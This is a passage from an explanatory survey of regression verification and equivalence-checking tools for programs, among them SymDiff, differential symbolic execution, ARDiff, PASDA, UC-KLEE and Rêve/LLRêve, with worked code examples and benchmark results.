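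The relation doesn't have to involve equal outputs. In another example from Hawblitzel and colleagues, each version adds to its own global variable g:

```
old(x):  if x < 100:  g := g + x,   then call old(x + 1)
new(x):  if x < 100:  g := g + 2x,  then call new(x + 1)
```

The mutual summary is that if both versions start with the same x ≥ 0, and the old g is no larger than the new g, then the old g is still no larger at the end. To check this, SymDiff runs both bodies one after the other and assumes that the summary holds for the recursive calls. If x is below 100, the old g grows by x and the new g by 2x, so the old g is still no larger when the recursive calls begin. Otherwise, neither g changes. Induction on the depth of the recursive calls justifies the assumption about them, as in the rule of Godlin and Strichman.

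Without the requirement x ≥ 0, the old g could end up larger than the new one. If both versions start at x = −200 with g = 0, the values of x from −200 to 99 sum to −15,150, so the old g ends at −15,150 and the new g at −30,300.

Mutual summaries can also prove ordinary equality in cases where assuming equality for the recursive calls does not work. Lahiri's 2015 tutorial compares two ways of computing a factorial:

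```
f1(n):     if n = 0 return 1,  otherwise n * f1(n - 1)
f2(n, a):  if n = 0 return a,  otherwise f2(n - 1, a * n)
```

The second function accumulates the product in a, and the main program calls it with a = 1. The two functions take different numbers of arguments, and their recursive calls return different numbers. The right mutual summary is f1(n) × a = f2(n, a). For n = 0, both sides equal a. For larger n, applying the summary to the recursive calls gives f1(n − 1) × (a × n) = f2(n − 1, a × n). The left side is f1(n) × a and the right side is f2(n, a), so the summary holds for n. Setting a = 1 shows that the main programs return the same result.

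Hawblitzel and colleagues relied on the user or the compiler to write summaries like this one and to choose which calls to inline. SymDiff then completed the proof. They used this approach to check compiler optimizations, including loop unrolling. It failed when an optimization changed the order in which a loop updates an array, for example by running the loop backwards. RVT has a similar problem with two functions that sum an array from opposite ends.

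### Failing only where the old version failed

Differential assertion checking looks for an input on which the old version can finish with every assertion satisfied and the new version can finish with one violated. The new version has a differential error if such an input exists, and is relatively correct if none does.

SymDiff records failures in a variable called ok, which starts as true and becomes false when an assertion fails, without stopping the run. The claim to prove is that, on equal inputs, ok.1 from the old version implies ok.2 from the new one. SymDiff can write this mutual summary without information about the program's purpose.

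Lahiri's slides illustrate the method with two C procedures that copy a string from src to dst. The size parameter limits how many characters they may write, and a zero marks the end of a string.

```
version 1:  for (i = 0; *src && i < size - 1; i++)
                *dst++ = *src++;
            *dst = 0;

version 2:  for (i = 0; i < size - 1 && *src; i++)
                *dst++ = *src++;
            *dst = 0;
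```

The two versions differ only in the order of the two loop tests. The expression \*src reads the character at address src, and C evaluates the right side of && only if the left side holds. Version 1 therefore reads a character before it checks the limit. If size is 3 and the source is a longer string, version 1 reads three characters and copies two, while version 2 reads only the two it copies. The extra character may lie outside the string's memory.

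Proving version 2 safe by itself requires specifying the size of each buffer and how src, dst and size are related. It also requires a loop invariant stating that dst stays within its buffer. Without these, a checker reports false alarms, such as an invalid dst when size is 1.

SymDiff can check relative correctness without a definition of which addresses are valid. Before each memory access, it asserts Valid(p), where p is the address and Valid is an uninterpreted predicate, a yes-or-no property about which the tool assumes nothing. Both versions share the same Valid. If version 2 is correct relative to version 1 for every possible Valid, it accesses only addresses that version 1 also accesses.

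The proof uses a coupling invariant, a relation between the states of the two runs that holds at every pair of matched points. Here the matched points are the starts of corresponding loop rounds, and the invariant has six parts:

- src is the same address in both versions
- dst is the same address in both versions
- size has the same value in both
- the counter i has the same value in both
- memory has the same contents in both
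- if version 1 has not failed an assertion, neither has version 2 (ok.1 implies ok.2)

Suppose all six parts hold at the start of a round. Version 1 reads the character at src, and version 2 reads the same character or none. The two versions then make the same decision about whether to continue, because the order of the tests doesn't change whether both are true. If they continue, they copy the same character to the same address, which preserves the first five parts. Version 1 also accesses every address that version 2 accesses in this round, so if version 2 accesses an invalid address, version 1 does too. This preserves the last part. After the loop, both versions write the final zero to the same address.

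The check is not symmetric. With version 2 as the standard for version 1, SymDiff finds a counterexample in which size is 0, dst is valid and src is not. Version 1 reads src on this input, but version 2 does not.

### Finding the invariants automatically

SymDiff can find most such invariants itself. For each pair of procedures, with loops again turned into recursion, it builds a form of product program, a single procedure containing both bodies. It records the arguments and results of the calls in each body, then adds a call to the combined version of the two called procedures and requires this call to reproduce the recorded results. SymDiff can then use facts about a pair of called procedures when it reasons about their callers. The combined program is an ordinary Boogie program, so existing tools for finding invariants work on it.

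Lahiri and colleagues used an algorithm called Houdini, which selects from a list of candidates. For each pair of matching integer variables, SymDiff proposes that the old value is at most the new one and that the new value is at most the old one. For Boolean variables, it proposes an implication in each direction, and for everything else it proposes equality. Houdini assumes all the candidates, removes those it can't prove from the others, and repeats this until each remaining candidate can be proved from the rest. For the string copy, it kept 28 of 29.

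The researchers tested this on five real repairs from Verisec, which pairs short excerpts from open-source programs containing buffer overflows with their patched versions. A buffer overflow is an access beyond the end of a block of memory. The excerpts came from Apache, MadWifi and Sendmail and were about 20 to 50 lines long. SymDiff proved that each patched version accesses no memory that the faulty version does not. Four proofs were automatic. The fifth, for an Apache example, needed an extra handwritten invariant that a loop index never decreases.

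One of the Sendmail repairs shows why equality between variables isn't always enough. Both versions store characters in a buffer at position fb and then increase fb. The faulty version never stops increasing it, whereas the repaired one resets fb to 0 at the end of the buffer. From then on, the two values differ, but the repaired version's fb is never larger. The proof uses this inequality and assumes that if an address is valid, all smaller addresses are valid too. Without that assumption, SymDiff would have to keep a history of the addresses the faulty version had already used.

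These proofs rule out one kind of new fault, but they do not show that the patches removed the old overflows. If the faulty version fails on an input, a patched version that still fails on it would pass the check.

Lahiri and colleagues also used the method to reduce warnings about null pointers, which point to no object. They checked 127 versions of seven C programs into which other researchers had inserted bugs. When SymDiff checked the changed code without the old version, it raised warnings in 848 procedures. Differential checking reduced this to 290. On the Windows drivers, the number fell from 16 to 6. The researchers could reduce the 290 to 22 by assuming, without proof, that paired procedures behave identically when other procedures call them, but this assumption risks hiding a real fault.

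These results address part of Lahiri's objection to equivalence. Programmers rarely want a new crash or invalid memory access, so SymDiff can check for these without knowing the purpose of an edit. Changes to ordinary outputs are harder to check because some are intended, and relative correctness doesn't cover them unless an assertion does. For example, a string-copy procedure with an empty body is relatively correct with respect to both versions above because it accesses no memory.

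A user can make the check stricter by asserting an uninterpreted predicate of the outputs at the end of each version. The new version then passes only if it is partially equivalent to the old one. This is again too strict for an intended change, where the check has to allow some differences in output and forbid others. Lahiri and colleagues report that separating intended from unintended changes is the hardest problem in presenting differences to users.

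### Carrying assumptions to the next version

Static checkers, which look for faults without running the program, often hide warnings they already gave for the previous version. Many identify an old warning by its position and text. If a programmer inserts a new assertion on the line where an old one was, a checker that matches only line numbers may hide the warning about the new assertion and repeat the warning about the old one.

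In *Verification Modulo Versions*, Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues instead analyse the old version to extract a condition on values that come from outside the code, and add that condition to the new version as an assumption. An ordinary checker then analyses the new version. This requires less pairing than SymDiff, since the tool only has to match the entry points and the names of the functions that the code calls.

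The guarantee depends on the type of condition. A sufficient condition ensures that the old version never fails. For example, if the old version gets a number y from an outside function and sometimes asserts that y > 0, then y > 0 is a sufficient condition. If the new version subtracts 2 from y before the same assertion, it can fail at y = 1, which is a regression.

A necessary condition holds in every run of the old version that ends without a failure. Suppose the old version either asserts that y > 0 or fails, depending on something the checker can't predict. No condition on y makes this version safe, but y > 0 is necessary for it to run without failing. Suppose the new version asserts y > 0 when y is odd and y > 1 when y is even. If y is positive, the assertion holds in either case, because the smallest positive even number is 2. The new version therefore can't fail for any y on which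 the old version can succeed. This proves relative correctness without combining the two programs.

Logozzo and colleagues built the method with necessary conditions into cccheck, a checker for C#, partly because good necessary conditions are easier to compute than good sufficient ones. The method reduced alarms by 72.6% on the three largest projects in ActorFx, an open-source code base. After they added a few contracts by hand, no false alarms remained. They report similar results on a larger production code base, and Lahiri's 2015 tutorial gives a figure of 80% without naming the code. Some of the hidden alarms may point to real faults already in the old version.

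## How differential symbolic execution compares two methods

Differential symbolic execution compares two versions of a method (the Java word for a procedure) and lists the inputs on which their results differ, along with both results. Person, Dwyer and colleagues introduced it in *Differential symbolic execution* (2008), the same year Godlin and Strichman published their proof rules. RVT, by contrast, either proves two functions equivalent or fails to. A list of differences is also useful when a programmer meant to change the results, because it shows whether anything else changed.

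Person and Dwyer explain in *Generalized Abstract Symbolic Summaries* why comparing source code isn't enough. Suppose an engineer fixes a fault in a large system that has just passed all its checks. A tool that traces which components depend on the edited lines will probably flag most of the system, even if the fix changes the behaviour on only a few inputs. If the engineer knows which inputs those are, they need to rigorously test the system only on those inputs.

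### Paths and their effects

The tool writes the result of symbolic execution as a summary with one entry for each path. An entry pairs the path's condition with its effect, which is the final value of everything the method writes. For the program with the changed line, the two summaries are:

```
old:  (i <= 0,  output 0)    (i > 0,  output i)
new:  (i <= -1, output 0)    (i > -1, output i + 1)
```

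No input satisfies two conditions in the same summary, so the conditions divide the inputs into separate sets, called partitions.

A tool can find the differences by combining each path of the old version with each path of the new one. If i ≤ −1, both versions output 0, so the tool discards this case. It also discards the combination of i > 0 and i ≤ −1, which no number satisfies. The other two combinations are the known differences, at i = 0 and for positive i. A programmer who expected only the change for positive numbers can then see the change at i = 0.

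A tool that only checks whether two versions are equivalent can write each summary as a single formula over the inputs and the output. For the old version, the formula M is "(i ≤ 0 and output = 0) or (i > 0 and output = i)". If M′ is the formula for the new version, the tool gives an SMT solver ¬(M ⇔ M′), which holds when exactly one of M and M′ is true. Here the solver could return i = 0 with output 0, which satisfies only M. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the versions are equivalent.

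### Equal outputs from different partitions

Two versions are functionally equivalent if they have the same effects on every input. Partition-effects equivalence is stricter. It also requires the two summaries to divide the inputs in the same way, so that each path in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same condition and the same effect. Two ways of computing an absolute value show the difference:

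```
old(x):  if x > 0   return x,  otherwise return -x
new(x):  if x >= 0  return x,  otherwise return -x
```

Both versions return 0 when x is 0, because −0 is 0. They also agree on every other whole number, so they are functionally equivalent. But the old version puts 0 in the partition x ≤ 0, and the new version puts it in x ≥ 0. Neither condition has an exact counterpart in the other version, so the two are not partition-effects equivalent.

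The inputs 5 and 0 cover both branches of the old version but only one branch of the new version, so a tester who wants to run every path now also needs a negative number. A programmer who only wants to know whether callers will get the same answers can ignore the change. Person's 2009 dissertation, also called *Differential symbolic execution*, describes the technique as supporting several types of equivalence checking, each of which can report the differences as sets of inputs with their effects.

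### Replacing unchanged code with symbols

A loop that repeats an unknown number of times has a separate path for each possible number of iterations. Symbolic execution can't list all these paths, so most tools stop after a fixed number of iterations. Differential symbolic execution can often avoid this limit because two successive versions share most of their code.

Before it builds the summaries, the tool finds blocks of code that are identical in both versions and determines which variables each block reads and writes. It replaces each block with one uninterpreted function for each variable written, whose arguments are the variables read. For example, an unchanged loop that reads a and n and writes total becomes total := U(a, n), so the tool no longer has to count the loop's iterations. RVT uses uninterpreted functions for function calls, whereas differential symbolic execution can use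 them for any unchanged block of code.

This is harder for programs that build structures in memory, because it is hard to determine what a block may read or write. Person and Dwyer use the example of a method that copies the value of a linked list's last node into the node before it, then removes the last node. An unchanged loop first walks the list to find the place. Ordinary symbolic execution has to consider lists of every length. Their extension records that the loop reads the links between nodes and may move a pointer called cur. It then considers only two cases, one where cur stays where it was and one where cur points to an unknown node f(α), where α stands for the values the loop reads.

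The two cases cover lists of every length, but they also include situations that can't occur. Person and Dwyer argue that this is less of a problem for comparing versions than for generating tests. A block that computes the same thing in both versions usually produces the same impossible behaviour in both, and the comparison discards it. They had not yet evaluated this extension when they described it.

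### False differences and how ARDiff removes them

Sometimes the hidden code contains a fact that the proof needs. Badihi, Akinotcho and colleagues (2020), in *ARDiff*, give an example based on a method for Bessel's differential equation, which engineers use in signal processing. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
bessel(norm, arg):
    acc    := 200
    res    := 1
    bess   := 2^norm * norm
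    twoarg := 2 * arg
    if norm <= 0:  return arg * 2^norm
    if arg = 0:
        res := twoarg * bess           (new version: twoarg)
    otherwise:
        for j from 1 to norm:
            bess := j * acc * twoarg
            res  := res + 2^bess
        res := res / (200 + bess)      (new version: acc + bess)
    return res
```

Neither edit changes the method's behavior. In one, twoarg is 0 when arg is 0, so multiplying it by bess has no effect. In the other, acc is always 200.

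Differential symbolic execution hides the line acc := 200 because it is the same in both versions. The solver may then give acc the value 7, which makes the two divisions differ. It may also give twoarg a value other than 0 when arg is 0. Either choice can produce a false difference. If the tool hid nothing, it would have to limit the number of loop iterations and reason about powers, which solvers handle badly.

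ARDiff starts by hiding all the unchanged code it can, then restores one statement at a time until the solver can prove the versions equivalent or different. To choose which statement to restore, it looks for a symbol with some value that would make the two summaries agree, whatever values the other symbols took. It also looks for symbols that occur a different number of times in the two summaries. It then picks the simplest of the statements these symbols stand for, based on how many loops enclose each statement and how many multiplications, powers and similar operations it contains.

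In the Bessel example, acc and bess each occur a different number of times in the two summaries. ARDiff restores acc := 200 first because that line is simpler than the definition of bess, which would have brought a power into the formula and left the solver without an answer. This removes the false difference in the division, but the solver still finds the other one. ARDiff then finds that the versions would agree if twoarg were 0, and restores twoarg := 2 * arg. The proof now succeeds with the loop and all the powers still hidden.

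Because the symbols over-approximate the code they replace, a proof of equivalence is valid even if some symbols remain in the formulas, but a reported difference may be false. After such a report, ARDiff restores more code unless the summaries would differ whatever the symbols meant.

Badihi and colleagues tested ARDiff on 73 equivalent and 69 non-equivalent pairs of methods, with a limit of 300 seconds per pair. It solved 63 of the equivalent pairs and 38 of the non-equivalent ones, while differential symbolic execution without the restoring step solved 35 and 27. Restoring randomly chosen statements solved 50 and 34, so much of the improvement came from restoring code at all, and the choice of statement mattered mainly for the equivalent pairs. For three of the 63 equivalent pairs, ARDiff had to limit the number of loop iterations, so those results hold only up to that number.

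These figures have two weaknesses. Badihi and colleagues couldn't obtain the original tool for differential symbolic execution, so they wrote their own version of it. They also made most of the changes themselves, applying one to three edits to existing numerical methods. For the equivalent pairs, they used standard refactorings where they could and otherwise inserted code with no effect. The results therefore show what the restoring step adds on difficult arithmetic, but not how often the tool would succeed on a programmer's own edits.

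### Following only the affected paths

Differential symbolic execution hides code that has not changed. Directed incremental symbolic execution, which Person and three colleagues introduced in 2011, instead skips paths that the edit can't affect. A quick analysis of the source first estimates which statements depend on the edited lines. Symbolic execution then explores only the paths that these statements may alter and produces a path condition for each. The analysis does not trace effects from one method to another.

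Backes and colleagues later used the same idea to check equivalence. Their technique drops every part of a summary that contains no affected statement, and they proved that its verdicts are correct up to the chosen limit on loop iterations. In the Bessel example, neither edit can affect the path for norm ≤ 0, so the technique skips this path when it compares the two methods.

The loop stays, however, because the analysis classes a statement inside it as affected, even though the loop's code is unchanged. The tool then has to limit the number of iterations and reason about the powers, and the solver returns no answer. Badihi and colleagues, again using their own implementation, found that this technique solved 51 of the 73 equivalent pairs and needed a loop limit for eight of them. ARDiff solved all 51 and 12 more.

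The two techniques had nearly equal results on non-equivalent pairs, at 36 and 38. In three cases, only the technique of Backes and colleagues succeeded, because the edit affected a very small part of the method. ARDiff kept restoring code in these methods until it ran out of time or produced a formula that the solver couldn't handle. Badihi and colleagues suggest combining the two techniques.

### Carrying differences up to the callers

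All of these tools compare one method with its counterpart, but an edit deep inside a program matters to users only if it changes what the whole program does. The analysis by Trostanetski and colleagues is designed to check whether it does. For each pair of procedures, their tool builds a difference summary with two sets of inputs, those on which the procedures are known to end with different results and those on which they are known to end with the same result. Both sets may be incomplete, but they can only grow as the tool explores more paths, so a user can stop it at any time and keep what it has found.

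Trostanetski and colleagues illustrate the sets with a pair of procedures like this:

```
old(x):  if x < 0   return -1
         if x >= 2  return x
         while x = 2:  x := 2
         return 3

new(x):  the same, except that the second test is x > 4
```

When x is 4, the old version returns 4 and the new one returns 3. When x is 3, the two follow different paths but both return 3. When x is 2, the old version returns 2 and the new one loops forever. The tool can place 4 in the set of differences and every number except 2 and 4 in the set of agreements. It can never place 2 in either set, because it builds both sets from paths that end.

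Like RVT, the tool works upwards from called procedures to their callers, but it starts with the edited procedures and uses their summaries in place of their code. If the two versions of a procedure agree on all inputs, unchanged callers need no further analysis on its account. If the versions differ, the tool checks whether the callers ever pass in the inputs that produce the difference.

The tool replaces parts of a procedure it has not yet explored with uninterpreted functions, which can again produce false differences. In one example, both versions call an absolute-value procedure on 5 and then return different results if the answer is 0. The answer is never 0, but the tool can't determine this while the called procedure is an uninterpreted function. It therefore explores the path that procedure takes for the input 5, but not the path for negative inputs, and the false difference disappears.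 When a caller passes in only a few values, this kind of refinement can take less computation than ARDiff's, which restores a statement for all inputs.

Trostanetski and colleagues tested the tool on 28 pairs of small C programs. It proved all 16 equivalent pairs equivalent and fully described the differences in the other 12. When they switched off the further exploration of hidden code, it proved 11 of the equivalent pairs and fully described the differences in 7 of the others. RVT proved four of the equivalent pairs, and SymDiff proved two. The comparison favours the new tool because its developers chose the programs to demonstrate its benefits. They acknowledge that RVT and SymDiff can prove equivalences that it can't.

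### Exact arithmetic on a limited number of paths

Several of the tools described so far simplify the program to reason about it. SymDiff, for example, treated machine integers as unbounded in the compiler experiments. Under that assumption, x + 1 is always larger than x. On a real machine, adding 1 to the largest unsigned 32-bit number gives 0, so replacing the test x + 1 > x with "true" changes the program's behavior.

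UC-KLEE, which Ramos and Engler present in *Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code*, compares two C functions without a handwritten test. It creates the inputs itself, including nested data structures, and checks that both functions produce equal outputs. It models every bit exactly but covers only a finite number of paths. It often covered every possible path for inputs of a given size, which amounts to a proof for that size but leaves larger inputs unchecked.

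UC-KLEE does not require the two functions to have similar code. Ramos and Engler used it to compare two independent implementations of the C library, successive versions of one of them, and the same code compiled at different levels of optimization. They also compared functions with themselves. Since a function can't differ from itself, any reported difference had to come from the compiler or from UC-KLEE, and they found errors in both this way.

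In *Under-Constrained Symbolic Execution* (2015), Ramos and Engler extended the tool to larger C and C++ systems by starting at individual functions instead of at the beginning of the program. This avoids the paths that lead up to a function, but without information about which inputs the rest of the program can supply, the tool may report a difference on an input that never occurs. Trostanetski and colleagues object that this version gives no guarantee about its results and doesn't trace differences back to the inputs of the whole program.

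*Automating Differential Testing with Overapproximate Symbolic Execution* (2023) applies the same approach to regression testing. The technique finds functions that can reach edited code and runs both versions symbolically, starting from those functions. If a run reaches an edit, the technique compares the corresponding program states and records the differences for developers.

### Verdicts for pairs that the solver can't decide

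ARDiff can answer "equivalent", "not equivalent" or "unknown", and an "unknown" gives the programmer nothing to act on. Glock, Pichler and Pinzger (2023), in *PASDA*, present a tool that reports what it has established about each partition. Take these two versions:

```
old(x):  if x <= 0  return 1
         if x > 9   return tan(x)
         if tan(x) < 0   return -1,  otherwise return 0

new(x):  if x <= 0  return 2
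         if x > 9   return tan(2x)
         if tan(2x) < 0  return -1,  otherwise return 0
```

ARDiff reports "unknown" because the solver can't fully reason about the tangent. But the versions differ when x is 0 or less, since one returns 1 and the other returns 2. PASDA checks each partition separately, so the partition where x is 0 or less is enough to prove that the versions are not equivalent. This idea comes from the partition-based verification of Böhme and colleagues. Their tool runs both versions on a random input, checks all other inputs that follow the same two paths, and then picks a new input from the remaining ones.

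Of the remaining partitions, PASDA labels x above 9 "unknown". For x between 0 and 9, it checks the case where tan(x) is negative and tan(2x) is positive, in which the versions return −1 and 0. The solver can't confirm that any such x exists, although x = 2 is an example, so PASDA reports "maybe not equivalent".

PASDA symbolically executes a product program, which runs both versions on the same input. It hides no code on its first attempt. If that attempt doesn't determine whether the versions are equivalent, PASDA hides the unchanged code and restores it step by step, as ARDiff does.

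The tool also reports "maybe equivalent" for a whole pair of programs when it finds at least one partition on which the versions agree or may agree, and none on which they differ or may differ. Partitions it abandoned because a loop ran too long don't prevent this result, so, like a passed set of tests, it doesn't rule out a difference that appears only in later iterations.

Glock and colleagues evaluated PASDA on 141 of the pairs that Badihi and colleagues had assembled. The table gives the number of pairs that each tool correctly proved equivalent or non-equivalent within an hour:

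| Tool | Equivalent pairs (73) | Non-equivalent pairs (68) |
|---|---|---|
| Differential symbolic execution | 30 | 21 |
| ARDiff | 49 | 37 |
| Partition-based verification | 42 | 53 |
| PASDA | 51 | 53 |

The original partition-based tool was not available, so Glock and colleagues used PASDA's first attempt instead. PASDA therefore could not do worse than this baseline, and the comparison mainly shows how much hiding code helps. It helped with nine more equivalent pairs and no non-equivalent ones, which is consistent with the technique, because a difference found in hidden code may not be real. ARDiff did much worse than PASDA on non-equivalent pairs, where examining one partition at a time can be enough.

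The "maybe" verdicts were right for 70% to 75% of the undecided equivalent pairs and for 55% to 85% of the undecided non-equivalent ones, depending on the time limit. After an hour, only about 20 equivalent and 15 non-equivalent pairs were still undecided, so one pair changes the percentages at that limit by several points.

ARDiff's score also fell between the two studies. With the same 300-second limit, it proved 63 pairs equivalent in the 2020 experiments and 48 in these. The drop has no single obvious cause, because Glock and colleagues had repaired two faults that made the tool report false differences, and they also ran it on different hardware. The drop suggests treating small gaps between tools on this benchmark with caution.

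### Loops and the number of paths

The number of paths can double with every branch, so a method with 20 independent tests has up to 2^20 paths, or about a million. The combinations of ReLU phases in a network multiply in the same way as neurons are added. Comparing two summaries adds more work because Trostanetski and colleagues check each path of one version against each path of the other, so two summaries of a thousand paths each produce a million pairs. Hiding unchanged code removes the branches inside it, and skipping unaffected paths reduces the number further, but neither helps much if the edit affects most of the method.

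The programs in these experiments are small. In the benchmark that Glock and colleagues used, they average 52.5 lines and have at most 201. They work only with integers and decimal numbers, and contain no recursion. Badihi and colleagues had left out 14 methods that use strings or arrays, because the symbolic execution engine did not fully support them. Every tool they tried failed on their longest method, a sine function of 148 lines, both when the two versions were equivalent and when they were not.

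Loops are hard to analyze even in very short programs. In one group of tests by Trostanetski and colleagues, the old version of a procedure adds a to a total b times, and the new version adds b to it a times. The procedures agree on positive numbers, but for a = 1 and b = −1, the old version returns 0 and the new one returns −1. The main programs call them only with positive numbers, so the full programs are equivalent. The tool proves this by following the loops one iteration at a time, which took 1.7 seconds for the smallest of these programs and 49 seconds for the one with the longest loops. It could not prove in this way that the procedures agree on all positive numbers.

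Symbolic execution of sum_old and sum_new, the two sums from RVT's worked example, finds one path for n ≤ 1, another for n = 2, another for n = 3, and so on without end. RVT covers all of these paths with a single induction. Differential symbolic execution works best when an edit lies outside a loop and both versions use the loop's result in the same way, because it can then abstract the loop away. When the edit is inside the loop, a proof for any number of iterations needs either an induction like RVT's or an invariant that relates the two loops.

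## Verifying two versions as one combined program

Most verification tools look for invariants of a single program, not for ones that relate two loops. A product program avoids this problem by combining both versions into one program that runs them together, each on its own copy of the variables. An ordinary verifier can then check that equal inputs give equal outputs, because this is now a property of one program's final values. SymDiff and PASDA both build programs of this kind. *Relational Verification Using Product Programs* (Barthe, Crespo and Kunz, 2011) gave a general definition and used an existing verifier, Why, to check several standard loop optimizations.

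The idea is older than these tools. Naumann (2020), in *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic*, traces it to a little-known 1983 article by Nissim Francez. Francez pointed out that if you rename the second program's variables and run it after the first, you get an ordinary program to which ordinary proof rules apply. Security researchers later rediscovered this construction as a way to prove that a program doesn't leak secrets.

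### Running the versions in sequence or in lockstep

Take the two sums from 1 to n in RVT's worked example, now written as loops. The old version uses the counter i and the total t, and the new one uses j and u. The simplest product program runs one after the other:

```
i := 1, t := 0
while i <= n:  t := t + i,  i := i + 1
j := 1, u := 0
while j <= n:  u := j + u,  j := j + 1
check: t = u
```

The first loop finishes before the second starts, so proving that u will end up equal to t requires an exact formula for t. The verifier must infer that t = i(i − 1)/2 at the start of every iteration of the first loop, and the matching formula for the second. Together, these formulas fully describe what the program computes, and regression verification was supposed to make such a description unnecessary.

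The other way is to interleave the two loops, so that each round of the combined loop performs one round of each version:

```
i := 1, t := 0, j := 1, u := 0
while i <= n or j <= n:
    if i <= n:  t := t + i,  i := i + 1
    if j <= n:  u := j + u,  j := j + 1
check: t = u
```

Here the coupling invariant is that the two versions have equal totals and equal counters. This is true at the start. If it is true at the beginning of a round, both versions add the same number to equal totals and move to the same next number, so it is still true at the end of the round. As when comparing a loop with its own copy, the verifier never needs the formula for the sum.

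Interleaving the two versions doesn't change their results, because they share no variables. For n = 3, Felsing and colleagues would rearrange the rounds from old, old, old, new, new, new to old, new, old, new, old, new. If one loop runs longer than the other, the two "if" tests in the combined loop let its remaining rounds run at the end.

### Finding the coupling invariant with a solver

The verifier still has to find the coupling invariant. Rêve, the tool by Felsing and colleagues, puts a placeholder C where the invariant should go and writes down the conditions that C has to meet. For the two sums, they look like this:

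```
start:           C(n, 1, 0, 1, 0)
both continue:   if C(n, i, t, j, u) and i <= n and j <= n,
                 then C(n, i + 1, t + i, j + 1, j + u)
only old does:   if C(n, i, t, j, u) and i <= n and j > n,
                 then C(n, i + 1, t + i, j, u)
only new does:   if C(n, i, t, j, u) and i > n and j <= n,
                 then C(n, i, t, j + 1, j + u)
both stop:       if C(n, i, t, j, u) and i > n and j > n,
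                 then t = u
```

Conditions of this form are called Horn constraints. Each is an implication that may use placeholders among its premises but has at most one in its conclusion. Solvers such as Eldarica and Z3 search for a formula to replace C that makes all the constraints true. The formula "i = j and t = u" does so here. It also rules out the two cases in which only one loop continues, since equal counters pass or fail the loop test together.

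If the solver finds a formula, the versions are equivalent. If it finds a counterexample, they really do differ, because Rêve does not replace the code with a fixed over-approximation. The search may also run forever. Both conclusions assume that the two programs terminate and that integers have no upper limit. Rêve doesn't support arrays.

Rêve treats recursive functions the same way, using a placeholder for the mutual summary. One of its examples resembles the two factorials that SymDiff can prove equal once a user supplies the relation between them. The old function adds n to its own result for n − 1, and the new one passes a running total s down through the calls. Eldarica took about three seconds to find that, for equal n, the old result plus s equals the new result. This relation involves only addition, even though the formula for the sum involves multiplication.

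Felsing and colleagues compared Rêve with RVT on 32 pairs of programs, with a limit of ten minutes for each:

| Tool | Equivalent pairs proved (23) | Non-equivalent pairs refuted (9) |
|---|---|---|
| RVT | 8 | 0 |
| Rêve with Z3 | 4 | 9 |
| Rêve with Eldarica | 20 | 9 |

RVT effectively tries only one coupling invariant, that equal arguments give equal results. Rêve lets the solver find the invariant, which explains most of its lead on the equivalent pairs. The choice of solver matters just as much, since Z3 and Eldarica got different results from the same constraints. But RVT proved one pair equivalent that Rêve could not, two versions of the Ackermann function, which passes the result of one recursive call as an argument to another.

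The programs are small, at 16 to 53 lines for both versions together, and one of the 20 proofs needed manual help. When the researchers made the recursive sum wrap around like a machine integer, Rêve timed out. They also placed one pair inside a larger program that was otherwise identical in both versions. As the code grew from 22 lines to 42, Eldarica's time rose from 3.9 to 8.0 seconds. This test is very small, but it doesn't support their statement that the effort hardly depends on program size.

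Felsing and colleagues can tell in advance that suitable invariants exist for some kinds of change. Equality of all variables is enough if the versions have the same control structure and each loop or function body is equivalent to its counterpart. Simple relations also exist if the programmer has renamed variables, shifted them by a constant or changed their sign. They think an automatic proof is unlikely if the programmer has replaced one sorting algorithm with a completely different one.

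### Standard-library functions in C

The first version of Rêve accepted only a small part of C. It couldn't handle a loop that ends early with "break" or "return", or even a "for" loop. In *Relational Program Reasoning Using Compiler IR*, Kiefer, Klebanov and Ulbrich avoided writing rules for each of these constructs by starting from the output of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. LLVM translates C into a simpler language in which only jumps and function calls determine what runs next.

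LLRêve requires the user to mark matching points in the two versions, with at least one mark in every loop. It then splits each program at the marks into loop-free segments and creates a placeholder for the relation between the two versions at each matched pair of marks. The constraints require that if the relation at one pair holds and both versions run to the next pair, the relation there holds too.

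One example is memchr, a C library function that searches the first n bytes of a block of memory for a character. The implementation in the dietlibc library lowers n before each round of its loop, while the one in OpenBSD lowers it afterwards. In a search of 100 bytes, n is 99 in dietlibc and 100 in OpenBSD when the two first reach their marks. The coupling invariant is that OpenBSD's n is larger by one, while the current address, the character and the contents of memory are the same. LLRêve proved the two implementations equivalent. It also produced a counterexample that exposed a bug in an early dietlibc version, which returned the address just after the match.

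Kiefer and colleagues report 18 comparisons of 14 functions from dietlibc, OpenBSD and glibc, the standard library on most Linux systems. With Eldarica, LLRêve proved all 18 pairs equivalent, 16 in under five seconds and the slowest in 48 seconds. These results are stronger evidence than the earlier benchmarks because different people wrote the implementations for everyday use. But the functions are short, and the researchers describe them as a sample, so the results don't show how much of a C library the method can handle.

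Unlike UC-KLEE's comparisons of C libraries, LLRêve's proofs cover strings of any length. But they treat integers as unbounded, and the tool can't handle general operations on bits or floating-point numbers.

### Loops that fall out of step

Lockstep works well for the two sums because the loops run equally often and do the same thing in each round. Girka, Mentré and Régis-Gianas (2017), in *Verifiable Semantic Difference Languages*, give an example where the loops don't line up this way. Both versions add up the proper divisors of a number x, which are all its divisors except x. The old version tries every number from x down to 1, then subtracts x. The new version starts at x − 1, so it doesn't need the subtraction.

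If both loops start together, the old version is one number behind. For x = 6, the gap between the two totals after each round is 6, 6, 3, 4, 5 and 6. An invariant for this product program has to depend on whether the old version's next number divides x, and it needs a separate case for the last round. Girka and colleagues instead let the old version run one round alone before the loops proceed together. From then on, both versions try the same number in every round and the old total is always larger by exactly x, so the invariant needs only these two equations.

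In other pairs, one iteration of the new loop corresponds to several iterations of the old one. Felsing and colleagues studied a published optimization of a program that counts a number's digits. The old loop divides by 10 in each iteration, while the new one handles four digits at a time and is about seven times faster. Rêve could not relate one iteration to four, so the researchers first unrolled the old loop by hand. Eldarica then took 11.3 seconds to find an invariant, which is that while the loops run, both digit counts are equal and the old version's remaining number is the new version's divided by 10 and rounded down.

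LLRêve also lets one loop run extra rounds while the other waits, but the constraints this adds can keep the solver from finding an invariant. Users who are confident that the loops run equally often can switch these constraints off. LLRêve also aligns function calls, by looking for the longest sequence of calls that occurs in both versions in the same order. If one version calls g, g, h, h, g and the other calls g, g, g, h, h, it pairs two calls to g and two to h, and describes the remaining calls separately.

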